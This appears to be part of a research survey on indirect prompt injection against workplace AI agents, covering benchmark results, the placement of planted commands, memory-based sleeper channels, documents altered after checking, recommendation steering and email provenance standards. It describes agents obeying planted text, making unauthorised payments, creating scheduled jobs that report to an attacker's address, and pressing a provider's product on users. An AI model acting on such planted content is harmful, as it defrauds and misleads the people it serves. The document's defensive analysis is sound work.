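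On AgentDojo's tasks, with three attempts each, the near-target errors succeeded between 7.5% and 32.4% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 1.5% to 5.9% for the benchmark's ordinary goals. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.3% for the ordinary goals and 32.4% for the near-target errors. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 1.5% and 7.5%. All seven models also did worse against the near-target errors on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require agents to follow some legitimate instructions from third parties. There, the near-target errors succeeded between 16.5% and 43.4% of the time.

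GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent security depends heavily on what the attacker asks for, and anyone who saw only the 2.3% would think it very secure. Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained specifically to resist prompt injection, had the same weakness. When it answered questions about documents or did similar text tasks, its rate was 3.2% for ordinary goals and 36.7% for near-target errors.

The gap may be smaller in practice than these figures suggest. The model that wrote the attacks had access to the user's request and the correct answer, which an outsider usually doesn't, although the criminals who defrauded Norfund did know about the payment they were waiting for. Gong and colleagues also scored the two kinds of attack differently. A near-target attack succeeded if the agent made the specified tool call, whereas AgentDojo's own goals had to produce the intended change in the simulated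 office. They also ran the models with reasoning turned off or set low where they could, so the results may not hold for an agent that reasons longer before making a payment.

The experiments excluded errors that a model also made when nothing was planted. Otherwise, researchers could easily blame an attacker for wrong payments that agents make by themselves. In OpenAI's tests of ambiguous workplace tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 4.3%, even with a written policy on when to ask for confirmation.

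Zhang and colleagues kept the harmful result the same and changed the reason the agent received for it, while Gong and colleagues always planted an instruction and changed the result it asked for. Both found that an agent's resistance to the usual commands does not reliably predict whether it will get an amount or a date right. Gong and colleagues' results can't show whether Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would believe a false statement in a supplier's document with no instruction attached, the test that would matter most for an agent that handles invoices.

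### What simulated offices leave out

The company office in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark contains 10 emails, 15 documents, eight calendar events and 11 contacts. The researchers checked in advance that the agent would read the planted content during its task, and matched each attack to a decision the agent had to make. In a real mailbox, an agent might never open the attacker's email, or might open it during an unrelated task. The 17.0% success rate therefore applies only to attacks that reached the right agent during the right task. The share of all planted documents that would cause harm is probably much lower.

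The benchmark also makes the agent's job easier because the user's request specifies which source settles the decision. In practice, an employee who writes "please resolve this dispute" may not mention the order record. Zhang and colleagues had good reason to specify the source, since otherwise nobody could say for certain which answer was correct. But these agents accepted false claims even though the user had told them where to find the truth. An agent that has to work out which source to trust could do worse.

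These experiments also omit controls that companies place on their agents. The agents in the Amazon study could act without anyone's approval, and those run without a defence had no standing instructions from an employer. In practice, a company might hold a payment to a new account until someone had phoned the supplier. The benchmark measures whether the agent makes the mistake, but a good control can still prevent the loss.

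Yes-or-no scoring also doesn't measure how much money a failure loses. An agent that pays 51.0 instead of 50.0 gets the same failing score as one that approves a false refund of thousands of dollars. This is reasonable for studying how agents make decisions, but a company would need to weight each failure by its cost before comparing agents.

Unlike the criminals who defrauded Norfund, the attackers in Zhang and colleagues' simulated office plant their text once, before the agent starts, and can't respond to what it does. No replies arrive during the task, and no outsider edits a document after the agent has read it, so the results don't show whether the same false claim would have more influence at a different step.

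## Experiments on when and where an agent meets planted content

An agent might treat a supplier's message differently depending on whether it reads the message before or after checking the order and the delivery note. It might also give more weight to a comment in a team chat than to the same words in a ticket. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 looked for such differences. All four planted commands, so their results don't show when or where an agent is most likely to believe a false account number.

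### Content the agent never reads

Planted content can fail because the agent finishes its task without opening it, or because the agent reads it and doesn't act on it. An ordinary attack success rate treats both as the same failure. The conditional attack success rate counts only the runs in which the agent read the planted content. Multiplication connects the two rates:

attack success rate = share of runs in which the agent reads the content × conditional attack success rate

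If an agent opens a planted email in 40% of runs and obeys it in half of those, the attack success rate is 20%, and the conditional rate, which counts only runs where the agent opened the email, is 50%. A company estimating its losses needs the attack success rate. The conditional rate is better for judging whether an agent becomes more careful as a task goes on, because it excludes runs where the agent stopped before opening the email and so had nothing to resist.

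The two rates differ widely in Rashidi's *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026). ReAct is a common agent design in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Rashidi wrote 20 office scenarios, four each about calendars, email, files, access permissions and deleting data. Each scenario used three tools in sequence, for example to search for a file, open it and write a note. In each run, Rashidi added a command to one tool's result and recorded whether the agent carried it out. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

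| Tool result with the planted command | Runs | Runs in which the agent read it | Successful attacks | Attack success rate | Conditional attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 20 | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 20 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |

The attack success rate fell from 60% when the command was in the first tool result to 20% when it was in the second, mostly because the agent often finished before reaching the second. For example, when the user asked which meetings were scheduled for the week, the agent checked the calendar and answered without opening the contact list, whose result would have contained the command. The agent read the command at the second position in only seven of 20 runs, so even if it had obeyed 67% of the commands it read there, the overall rate would have dropped to 23%.

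The agent read the command equally often in the second and third tool results, but obeyed it half as often in the third. This could mean that agents become harder to divert once they are well into a task. Rashidi suggests that two ordinary tool results may give the model a clearer idea of its job, so that a stray command looks irrelevant. But the drop is only from four successes to two. Even for the larger difference, between 12 of 18 and 2 of 7, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.18).

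Rashidi also points out that the runs that reached a third tool came from longer tasks, which may differ in other ways. One of the two successes at the third position came from a calendar task in which the agent called the tools out of order, so it read the command earlier than its labeled position. In five combinations of scenario and position, a software fault kept the planted text from reaching the agent. The paper counts these as runs in which the agent never read the text. The fault affected tools that appear only second or third in these scenarios, so it made the later positions look somewhat safer.

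Rashidi also tested the fourth and fifth positions, and no attack succeeded in those 40 runs. This is weak evidence about long tasks, because no scenario needed more than three tools and the agent made enough extra calls to reach the command in only five of the runs.

In the four file scenarios, attacks succeeded twice at the first position and three times at the second. An agent can't summarise a report without opening it, so it has to read whatever the second tool returns. Paying an invoice also requires opening the attachment, so that task is more like the file scenarios than the question about meetings. Rashidi recommends screening at least the first tool result, where 12 of the 18 successful attacks occurred, and the second as well for tasks that involve files. A company should instead look at which documents its own agent has to read, since those could come at any step.

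### A 0% success rate with two explanations

Rashidi ran the same scenarios with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and no attack succeeded at any position. However, in nine of the 20 runs with a command in the first tool result, Haiku called no tools and so never saw the command, which means those runs don't test how it treats planted text. In those runs it answered directly or, in the deletion scenarios, declined the job or recommended that the user do it by hand.

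In the other 11 runs, Haiku used at least one tool and never obeyed the command, while GPT-4o-mini obeyed in 12 out of 18. With so few runs, Haiku's true rate of obeying when it uses tools could still be as high as about 26%. Rashidi expects Haiku's attack success rate to move towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if a company made it use tools in every scenario, but Haiku's 11 runs with tools don't support this.

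The paper also examines whether limiting the number of turns makes an agent safer, but its reported results conflict. With the command in the first tool result, a summary diagram gives attack success rates of 10% under a three-turn limit and 65% under a five-turn limit. The detailed results give 60% for both, and 65% for a seven-turn limit. The detailed figures are probably correct, because the paper's separate count of outcomes also lists 12 successes in 20 runs under the three-turn limit. If so, the limit made almost no difference, which is plausible because the agent usually finished these tasks within three steps.

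### Reading the same text earlier or later

The most careful test of reading order is *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Chicago. The team kept the planted text identical and changed only its location. They checked whether the agent had retrieved that exact text, and reported the attack success rate conditional on retrieval.

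The test of order used one office task that required GPT-5.4 to consult four sources: a Slack message, a GitHub code review comment, a Confluence wiki page and a Jira ticket. Four sources can be read in 24 orders, so the test used 24 versions of the request with the same meaning. Combining these with the four possible sources for the planted text, five attacker goals and three positions within the source gave 1,440 runs. Each source came first, second, third and last equally often, which separates the effect of the source from the effect of when the agent read it.

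The conditional success rate was 6.8% when the agent read the planted text first, 3.5% when it read it second, 5.4% third and 4.9% last. The rate didn't decline steadily, and the 95% intervals overlap (for example, 4.4% to 10.4% for the first position and 1.9% to 6.2% for the second). This is good evidence against a drop in this task as steep as Rashidi's, which went from 60% to 10%. Order may still have a small effect, since a real difference of two or three percentage points would be hard to detect at rates this low.

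Two other studies did find that timing mattered. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used language models to build 28 simulated workplaces, including a hospital billing system and a portal for employee benefits. Their 87 tasks take about 16 steps on average, far longer than Rashidi's. They planted a command at the earliest point where the agent would read it, the second earliest, or a random one. Commands planted earlier consistently succeeded more often.

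*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that look at screenshots and operate a computer as a person would. The benchmark has 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email program. For the email and messaging cases, the paper compared a command visible in the agent's first screenshot, such as one in the top email of the inbox, with a command that appeared only in a later screenshot. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was more vulnerable to the early command and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to the late one, but attacks succeeded at high rates against both models with either timing.

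### What explains the different results

Most of the decline Rashidi found came from agents that stopped before they reached the planted text. Guo and colleagues excluded such runs, so the two sets of results conflict much less than they seem to. The remaining difference is Rashidi's lower conditional rate at the third position, which comes from seven runs of an older and more easily misled model.

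ToolHazard is harder to reconcile with the placement study. Mou and colleagues planted commands only where an agent doing the normal task would read them, so unread text probably doesn't account for their result. But moving a command to an earlier step also moved it into a different record, such as from a patient's notes to a billing comment, so their comparison can't fully separate the effect of an earlier step from that of a more persuasive location. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by rotating the sources, but they tested only one task and one model. Order may make little difference among four sources and more in a task of 16 steps.

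The results for the two Claude models suggest there may be no general rule. Agents sometimes stop before they reach the last email, which would make late commands look less successful. Sonnet 3.5 showed the opposite pattern, so unread text can't explain its result. However, both models are now old, and the comparison used at most 39 cases because the benchmark contains only 26 email and 13 messaging cases for agents that control a whole computer.

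An effect that changes direction between two versions of one model is a poor basis for a security rule, so a company could not safely relax its checks on whatever its agent reads last. It would do better to identify the outside content the agent always has to read and test that content at several steps.

### Differences between sources

A message's location seems to matter more than its reading order, although the evidence is uneven. In the 1,440 office runs, GPT-5.4 followed the planted text 6.9% of the time in Slack, 5.8% in GitHub, 4.1% in Confluence and 1.4% in Jira. These rates differ somewhat more than those for reading order, but their intervals also overlap. Even the largest difference, between Slack (4.7% to 10.1%) and Jira (0.4% to 4.8%), is therefore uncertain.

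The differences are clearer in the other two simulated settings that Guo and colleagues built. In software projects, GPT-5.4 followed the same text 2.6 times as often when it was in a project's documentation as when it was in a code or data file. For one of the seven attacker goals, making a secret inventory of the computer's files, the rate was 86% in the main documentation file and 30% in data files. In a setting that combined office, chat, banking and travel tools, GPT-4o followed text on a web page or in a customer review in 55% to 64% of cases, depending on the attacker's goal, and text in an email in 19% to 36%.

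Guo and colleagues call this implicit trust, meaning that an agent behaves as if some parts of its surroundings are more trustworthy than others. They note that they measured only behaviour, not what happens inside the model. Part of the difference in software projects also has a simpler explanation. The user told the agent to look through the project's documentation before starting work, so the agent had some reason to take guidance from those files. An employee who tells an agent to follow the instructions in a supplier's onboarding pack would create a similar problem.

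The ranking of sources also differed between models. GPT-4o was most susceptible to text on web pages, in reviews and in files on the user's computer, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to text in shared documents and calendars. In software projects, Gemini opened the two documentation files in fewer than 5% of its runs, but when it did read them, it often followed the planted text. An ordinary success rate, which counts all runs, would therefore make documentation look safe for Gemini. If a company changed models, its agent might open different files and be susceptible to text in different sources.

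Position within a single source had a smaller effect. In the mixed office and travel setting, GPT-4o followed planted text 51.2% of the time when it was at the end of a source and 39.5% when it was at the start, but in software projects the rates for GPT-5.4 were 13.0% and 12.6%. Mou and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often in the later fields of a tool's response. This may be because later text is closer to the point where the model writes its next action.

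### Commands that resemble the user's request

Success also depends on how closely the planted command resembles the agent's current job. Cao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same set of malicious emails with two different user requests, running ten cases three times each per request. The model attempted the attacker's task in 29 of 30 runs (96.7%) when the user had asked it to reply to emails, and in 5 of 30 (16.7%) when the user had asked only for a summary.

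An agent asked to write replies is already expected to send messages, so one more looks like part of the job. A summary doesn't require the agent to send anything. Gong and colleagues' near-target attacks may have worked for the same reason. The difference between replying and summarising is much larger than any effect of reading order among the text-reading agents of 2026. A practical precaution is therefore to withhold the ability to send email from an agent that only needs to summarise an inbox.

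Longer jobs may also make agents less likely to obey a command they read. In software projects, Guo and colleagues found a conditional attack success rate of 23.8% for single tasks, 12.2% for jobs combining two or three tasks, and 10.7% for those combining four or five. The intervals for single and combined tasks don't overlap, but the groups contained different tasks, so the number of steps may not be the only cause. Both this finding and Rashidi's lower rate at the third position are consistent with the idea that more legitimate work in the prompt makes an agent harder to distract.

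### Differences between models

The largest differences in the placement study were between models. The table gives each model's conditional attack success rate with the same planted text.

| Model | Software projects | Office workflow | Mixed office, banking and travel tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
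| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 43.6% |

Attacks on GPT-5.6 and the two Claude models rarely succeed, so timing and location can make little difference. Many of the detailed findings about sources therefore describe GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o and may not apply to the strongest current models. Some of the differences between models may also come from the agent software, because in the first two settings the Claude models ran on Anthropic's software and all the others ran on OpenAI's.

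An attack success rate near zero applies only to the text the researchers planted. When Mou and colleagues presented commands in six formats, the rate ranged from 1.2% to 59.1% for GPT-5 and from 3.5% to 63.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the format. The placement study was right to use one fixed text to compare locations, but this makes it less useful for estimating a model's overall security.

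When the text failed, the agents usually said nothing about it. In the mixed setting, GPT-4o ignored the text in 81.3% of failed attacks, openly rejected it in 0.7%, and tried but failed to do what the attacker wanted in the rest. GPT-5.4 ignored the text in 66.8% of failures and rejected it in 33.2%. As with the false facts in Zhang and colleagues' study, an agent's silence doesn't mean nobody tried to mislead it.

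### Content that an agent stores and uses later

The four studies measured effects within a single task. An agent can also store planted content and act on it days later, when the attacker is no longer involved. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) defines a sleeper channel as a route by which outside content enters an agent, persists in storage, and later causes an action. The storage might be the agent's long-term memory, a file, a scheduled job, or a skill (a reusable set of instructions the agent has saved).

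The main example concerns OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs continuously on its owner's computer. An outsider sends an email recommending a daily check of the computer's health, and the agent saves a short note about it. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the check mentioned in the email. The agent retrieves the note and creates a scheduled job that reports to an address chosen by the outsider. OpenClaw treats the job as the owner's request. The agent is another confused deputy, because the owner authorised a health check but did not authorise sending the reports to that address.

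Once the job exists, an ordinary scheduling program runs it without consulting the language model, so improving the model's judgement couldn't help at that point. Other stored content takes effect only when the owner makes a related request or the agent's own routine brings it up. For an invoice agent, the equivalent of the health check might be a saved note that a supplier has changed banks. If the note doesn't record that this came from an unverified email, the agent may later treat it as something the company already knows.

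Maloyan and Namiot mainly propose a defence that tracks the origin of stored content, and they leave proper measurements of success to a later study. They do report a small trial in which they gave an unnamed advanced model the saved note, OpenClaw's usual security warning and the owner's request. The model created a valid job with the outsider's address in 19 of 20 runs, and in seven of ten runs of a two-stage version.

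This result is worrying for a system that relies on a warning, but the 20-run trial started with the note already in front of the model, which left out most of what makes delayed attacks uncertain. The agent would first have to save the content, keep the important detail when it shortens the note, and retrieve the note at the right moment. The 19 out of 20 figure is therefore closer to the success rate once those steps have happened than to the chance that such an email would work. The scenario also needs permissions beyond OpenClaw's baseline settings, including the scheduler and outgoing network access.

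Earlier research on poisoned memory, including *AgentPoison* and *MemoryGraft*, focused on what an agent remembers or retrieves. Maloyan and Namiot also cover files, skills and schedules, and they distinguish how long the content lasts from whether it takes effect through a different channel. The 30 runs so far cannot show whether planted content loses its influence as an agent does other work. Maloyan and Namiot plan to test this by measuring harmful actions after 50 ordinary exchanges, with at least 200 runs for each condition.

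### Documents that change after the agent has checked them

Stored content lets old text influence a new action. In a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, which is nearly the reverse, the agent relies on an old check of something that has since changed. Suppose an agent compares an invoice in a shared folder with the order on Monday and finds that they match. A manager approves the payment that evening. Overnight, someone with access to the folder replaces the account number in the invoice, and on Tuesday the payment tool opens the file again.

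A conditional attack success rate would miss this kind of failure because it counts only the runs in which the agent read the planted content, and in this example the agent read only the genuine version. Training a model to recognise suspicious text wouldn't help either, unless the agent reread the document. The change also doesn't have to be malicious. A supplier might correct an invoice after the agent has checked it, and the company would then pay the wrong amount.

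Lilienthal and Hong found opportunities for this flaw in 56 of 66 simulated tasks and also tested three countermeasures. One rewrites the user's request, one monitors whether the information has changed since the agent checked it, and one combines two tools so that the check and the action happen together. With all three in use, the share of tool-call sequences that were vulnerable fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is much lower than 56 out of 66, probably because an agent may not choose the risky sequence a task allows in a given run.

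A reduction from 12% to 8% leaves two thirds of the vulnerable sequences in place. These figures count vulnerable sequences, not successful attacks, so they don't measure how often a criminal would succeed in changing a document at the right moment. That should depend heavily on the length of the gap. A change within a second or two would probably require an automated attack, whereas anyone with access to a shared folder could edit an invoice overnight. For browser agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports that researchers found the flaw on many real websites as well as on test pages.

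### Agents that act without being asked

The agents described so far read planted content because a user gave them a job. A proactive agent decides when to offer help and what to suggest, using what it knows about the user, so it may raise a question the user was not thinking about. Wang and colleagues ran experiments on product content that steers an agent's recommendations. The product's provider had no access to the user's private information, but the agent did and could use it to supply personal reasons that made the product sound suitable.

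The researchers used GPT-5 as the assistant and six language models as simulated users. They tested three existing research environments for proactive agents, PARE, TGL and ProPerSim, which differ in how an agent gets information about the user and decides to speak. For each user model and environment, they ran 144 cases with neutral product content and the same 144 with content meant to steer the agent. The simulated user could then approve one of three products or none.

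Steering the agent raised the average approval of the provider's product from 9.5% to 86.9% in PARE, from 15.9% to 62.8% in TGL, and from 27.0% to 60.6% in ProPerSim. Approval rose in all 18 combinations of environment and user model.

Like reading and obeying, approval involves two steps: the agent recommends the product, and the user accepts the recommendation. When GPT-5 also played the user in ProPerSim, steering raised the share of cases with a recommendation from 38.9% to 74.3%, but acceptance of those recommendations only rose from 67.9% to 72.0%. Approvals therefore increased mainly because the agent recommended the product more often. In PARE, recommendations rose from 43.1% to 100%, and acceptance of them rose from 27.4% to 88.2%. The agent may have become more persuasive there, but the comparison isn't exact because it recommended the product in different cases with and without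 steering.

A further test suggests that the personal reasons mattered more than the amount of text. Wang and colleagues showed simulated users 43 pairs of saved recommendations for the same cases. Users accepted 55.8% of the recommendations without an added link to their needs, and 60.5% when these were made about twice as long. They accepted 90.7% of those that correctly linked the product to their needs. Users rejected every recommendation that described the wrong configuration, and approval was lower when the product was worse than its competitors, so there were limits to what the provider could achieve. Every product in the main experiment met the user's basic requirements.

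The researchers didn't run the same cases with an agent that waits for instructions, so these results don't show that proactive agents are easier to steer. Simulated users may also be more agreeable than real ones. A real purchasing manager might distrust an unexpected suggestion, or have a contract with another supplier that the agent doesn't know about.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the influence lasts beyond the first suggestion. In 25 other tasks, such as joining an event or taking on unpaid work, the assistant and the simulated user could exchange up to five messages each. When GPT-5 played both parts, the assistant supported the provider's goal at least once in 92% of the tasks with steering and 32% without. It did so in two or more replies, with a response from the user in between, in 44% of the tasks with steering and 28% without. The simulated user gave full approval in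 six tasks with steering and two without. Four additional approvals are too few to estimate reliably how often users would give in, but repeated support increased in all five pairings of assistant and user models tested.

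## What email, document and ticket records prove about origin

Models seem to judge a message largely by how it reads, which an attacker controls. Records of where the message came from are harder to fake because computers outside the attacker's control write many of them. Provenance is the record of who produced an input, which channel it came through, and what changed on the way. Email, shared documents and support tickets each keep only part of this record, and an agent often receives even less.

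### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

An email names its sender in two places. The sending server gives a return address when it connects to the receiving server, and the message also has a From line, which is the one people see. Email's original rules let a sender put any domain (the part of an address after the @) in either place.

*Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014) describes a way to check an email's return address. A company publishes a list of the servers that may send email in its name in the DNS, the public directory that computers use to look up internet names. When an email arrives, the receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the return address and checks whether the connecting server is on it.

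An SPF pass doesn't verify the From line. Kitterman warns that a malicious sender can pass SPF using their own domain and still name someone else in the From line. SPF also usually can't distinguish between people who use the same server, so the company's mail service has to stop one employee from writing as another.

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a cryptographic signature to a message. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) describes how the signing system calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of some or all of the message, and signs it with a private key. The receiving system fetches the matching public key from the signing domain's DNS records, recalculates the hash and compares the two. If someone has altered an account number in the signed text, the check fails.

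A valid DKIM signature shows only that the signed content hasn't changed since a domain signed it. The signer may be the author's employer, a mailing list or another service that handled the message, and its domain doesn't have to match the one in the From line.

DMARC connects these results to the From line. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) defines the current version, published in May 2026. The receiving server checks whether SPF or DKIM passed for a domain that matches the one in the From line. One matching pass is enough. "Strict" alignment requires the two domains to be identical, while "relaxed" alignment only requires them to belong to the same organisation's domain. An email from accounts@supplier.example with a signature from mail.supplier.example would pass the relaxed test and fail the strict one.

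The domain's owner chooses the test and can ask receivers to reject or quarantine email that fails. Receivers don't have to comply.

### What a pass leaves open

According to Herr and Levine, a DMARC pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain for that message. Suppose the invoice agent receives three emails about new bank details, all apparently from the packaging supplier:

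- An email with the supplier's exact domain, sent from a stranger's server, fails.
- An email from a domain that differs from the supplier's by one letter can pass, because the criminal owns that domain and can authorise a server for it.
- An email from the supplier's real mailbox, which a criminal has taken over, passes because the supplier's own system sent it.

Software can catch a misspelled domain by comparing it with the one in the supplier's record. SPF, DKIM and DMARC cannot catch a hijacked mailbox, because they authenticate the domain and not the person sending the message. A company that accepts changes of bank details by email alone therefore depends on the security of every supplier's mailbox.

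DMARC also ignores the display name, which many email programs show in place of the address. In the invented ServiceNow thread that Eaton describes, the latest message showed the name of a real employee at the target company but came from an unrelated domain, and replies would have gone to a different one. An agent whose email tool returned only the sender's name would miss the clearest sign of fraud in that message.

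Quoted messages are even weaker evidence. A DKIM signature on the latest message may cover the text it quotes, but it shows only that the signing domain sent the quotations in this form, not that the supposed authors wrote them. An agent can sometimes check by searching the company's mailbox for the original messages, which should each have their own authentication results from the day they arrived. A missing original is a reason to stop, although a genuine thread may have started before anyone copied the company in.

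A valid signature over a whole email shows that an attached PDF was part of the email when it was signed, but the sender may have received the PDF from anyone.

Most mail servers write the results of these checks into the message's headers, the technical lines that precede the text. Email programs rarely display the headers in full, and an agent sees them only if the developer of its email tool included them in the tool's output. If the tool returns only the sender, subject, date and body, the agent cannot tell whether the From line passed any check.

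### How often malicious email passes

Darktrace detected more than 116,000 phishing emails sent to its customers in professional sport between October 2025 and March 2026. *Cybersecurity for the Sports Sector* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of malicious emails passed DMARC. Jones attributes this to attackers using legitimate infrastructure and trusted platforms instead of forging domains.

The sample contains only email that Darktrace recognised as malicious, from one company's customers in one sector. If mail systems had already rejected many forged emails, the count would omit them and the share that passed would look higher. A high pass rate is therefore compatible with DMARC working as intended. The figure also doesn't separate misspelled domains from hijacked accounts, although software can catch misspelled domains much more easily.

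Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024) reports an earlier Darktrace analysis of 17.8 million phishing emails, 62% of which passed DMARC. The later figure of 84% covers only sports organisations, so the two figures don't show that the pass rate rose.

The 84% alone doesn't show whether a passing email is probably malicious, because that also depends on how much email is malicious to begin with and how often honest email passes. If, for illustration, 95% of honest email passes, a malicious email is 0.88 times as likely to pass as an honest one (84 ÷ 95), so a pass hardly changes the odds that an email is malicious. A malicious email is 3.2 times as likely to fail as an honest one (16 ÷ 5), so a failure is a reason for suspicion but far from proof.

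An authentication pass is much more useful when the company already knows which domain to expect. If the email passes for the exact domain in the supplier's record, the company can largely rule out a stranger who typed the supplier's address into the From line. An agent that receives "pass" without the domain can't rule this out.

### Forwarded email and ARC

Forwarding can make genuine email fail authentication. Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, explain that the forwarding server is usually missing from the original sender's SPF list. The DKIM signature may survive, but a mailing list can break it by adding a footer or changing the subject line. A supplier's genuine invoice might therefore fail DMARC after an employee's old address forwards it to the accounts department.

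The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was an attempt to preserve the earlier results. In the design of Andersen, Long and colleagues (2019), in *The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol*, each participating mail system does the following:

1. It checks the email on arrival and records the results.
2. It signs the message as it sends it on, including any changes it has made.
3. It seals its record together with the records of earlier systems, so that later systems can detect tampering with the chain.

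The final server can then see that the supplier's email passed authentication when the forwarder received it. It can't repeat that check, because the original connection is gone and the text may have changed. Andersen and colleagues therefore compare the record to testimony by an identifiable witness. A valid chain shows which system recorded the result, but a dishonest or compromised system can seal a false result.

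In practice, most receivers had no good way to decide which forwarders to trust. Adams and Levine report that even the early adopters relied on fixed lists of trusted forwarders, which can't cover the huge and changing number of forwarders on the internet. ARC also doesn't record what a forwarder changed. Adams and Levine's April 2026 draft recommends retiring ARC except within systems under one organisation's control. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes these standards, restarted its DMARC working group solely for this task. The IETF's *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc)* sets November 2026 as the date for requesting approval.

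A possible replacement, DKIM2, is still a draft. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), in its 1 November 2026 version, lets a domain record that it has handled a message. IETF's *DKIM2 Deployment Profile* (2026), an individual proposal from April, describes a feature that would let each handler record its changes to the body in enough detail to reconstruct the earlier version, but criticizes it for adding a lot of complexity. The feature would fill one of ARC's main gaps, but even a perfect record of changes would not reveal a hijacked mailbox.

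### Shared documents

A shared document has an owner, a list of people who may open or edit it, and usually a history of changes. The owner is the account that controls the file, and the person who holds that account may have written none of it. Companies transfer files when employees leave, and people often add to documents that someone else started.

A document's editor list shows who can change it now, but not who wrote a particular sentence. Suppose eleven employees and one person who works for a supplier can edit a spreadsheet of suppliers' bank details. If an account number is wrong, the list can't show which of them entered it. A former editor who is no longer listed may have entered it, or an employee may have pasted it from an email. If anyone with a link can edit the file, the list may not include the person who made the change.

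Permission to read a file is even weaker evidence of who wrote it. The permission check establishes only that the employee may see the text, and a stranger may have written that text, as EchoLeak showed.

Revision history comes closer to identifying an author. When an online platform logs each edit with an account and a time, the log can show that the supplier's contact replaced the account number on Monday night. It can also show that the document changed after the agent checked it. But the log identifies an account, not the person using it. If an employee pastes in a stranger's paragraph, the log attributes the addition to the employee's account.

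AI agents make these logs harder to interpret. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as having their own identities. The rest run them on shared access keys or on credentials borrowed from people. If an agent edits a spreadsheet with an employee's credentials, the edit history may name the employee, and a reader couldn't tell from that entry whether a person had considered the change.

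Some files contain earlier versions of themselves. The tax form in Eaton's case began as a blank scan, which someone filled in for a company called Scaled Solutions and then changed to show ServiceNow's details. The forms from the related attacks contained the same early versions. This is strong evidence that the forms shared a source and that ServiceNow had not prepared this one, but it doesn't identify who made them. A lack of earlier versions is no evidence that a form is genuine, because many ordinary PDFs have none. Correct company details were no evidence either, because everything on the form was public.

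A digital signature on a document works much like DKIM, except that the signer can be a named person. It shows that someone holding the signing key signed the document and that the signed content hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the signer wrote all of the content or that the content is true. A picture of a handwritten signature or a company stamp provides none of this protection, and Rimasauskas deceived banks with forged contracts and false stamps.

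An agent that opens a document usually works with the text of the current version. The platform may keep a detailed history, but the agent can't use it unless its tools can request it. Even then, a history organised by edit may not directly show who wrote the sentence the agent is about to rely on.

### Support tickets

When a visitor fills in a public support form, the ticket system can establish when the form arrived and perhaps which internet address it came from. The name and email address are whatever the visitor typed, unless the company required the visitor to log in or confirm the address. Without either check, a ticket in a supplier's name is weak evidence that the supplier sent it.

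Many support desks also turn incoming email into tickets. The gateway that does this typically takes the customer's name and address from the From line and copies the body into the ticket. If it doesn't also copy any SPF, DKIM and DMARC results, someone reading the ticket can't tell an authenticated sender from a forged one. A familiar ticket number in a reply shows which case the reply belongs to, but not who sent it.

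When a support system emails a customer's comment to staff, it sends the notification from the company's own domain. The notification can correctly pass DMARC even though the comment was written by someone outside the company whom nobody has verified.

Employees, customers and automated tools may all add to a ticket. Well-kept records include an author, a time and a visibility setting for each comment. The author label identifies the account that posted the comment, but someone else may have written the text, since employees often paste customers' words into internal notes. The visibility setting is even easier to misread. It controls who can read a note, so an "internal" note can still contain text from outside.

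AI tools can also obscure who influenced the text in a record. In the demonstration by Waizel and colleagues, the tool used the support engineer's permissions to write its answer into an outsider's ticket. Depending on how the company had set up the connection, the ticket might list the engineer as the answer's author. The next agent to read it would then see an employee's name on text that an outsider had influenced.

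An agent can at least distinguish a customer's claim from an employee's decision if the ticket tool returns each comment as a separate item with its author. If the tool returns the whole ticket as one block of text, the agent may have to rely on names and headings in that text, which a customer can also type.

### How provenance disappears before the agent acts

A supplier's email might, for example, have a PDF attached that gives a new account number. The mail server records a DMARC pass for the supplier's domain, and the PDF has a valid digital signature. A program then extracts the PDF's text for a language model to read, but the extracted text includes neither the DMARC result nor the signature. An agent summarises the text as "The supplier has changed its bank account" and gives the number. A second agent, which prepares payments, receives the summary.

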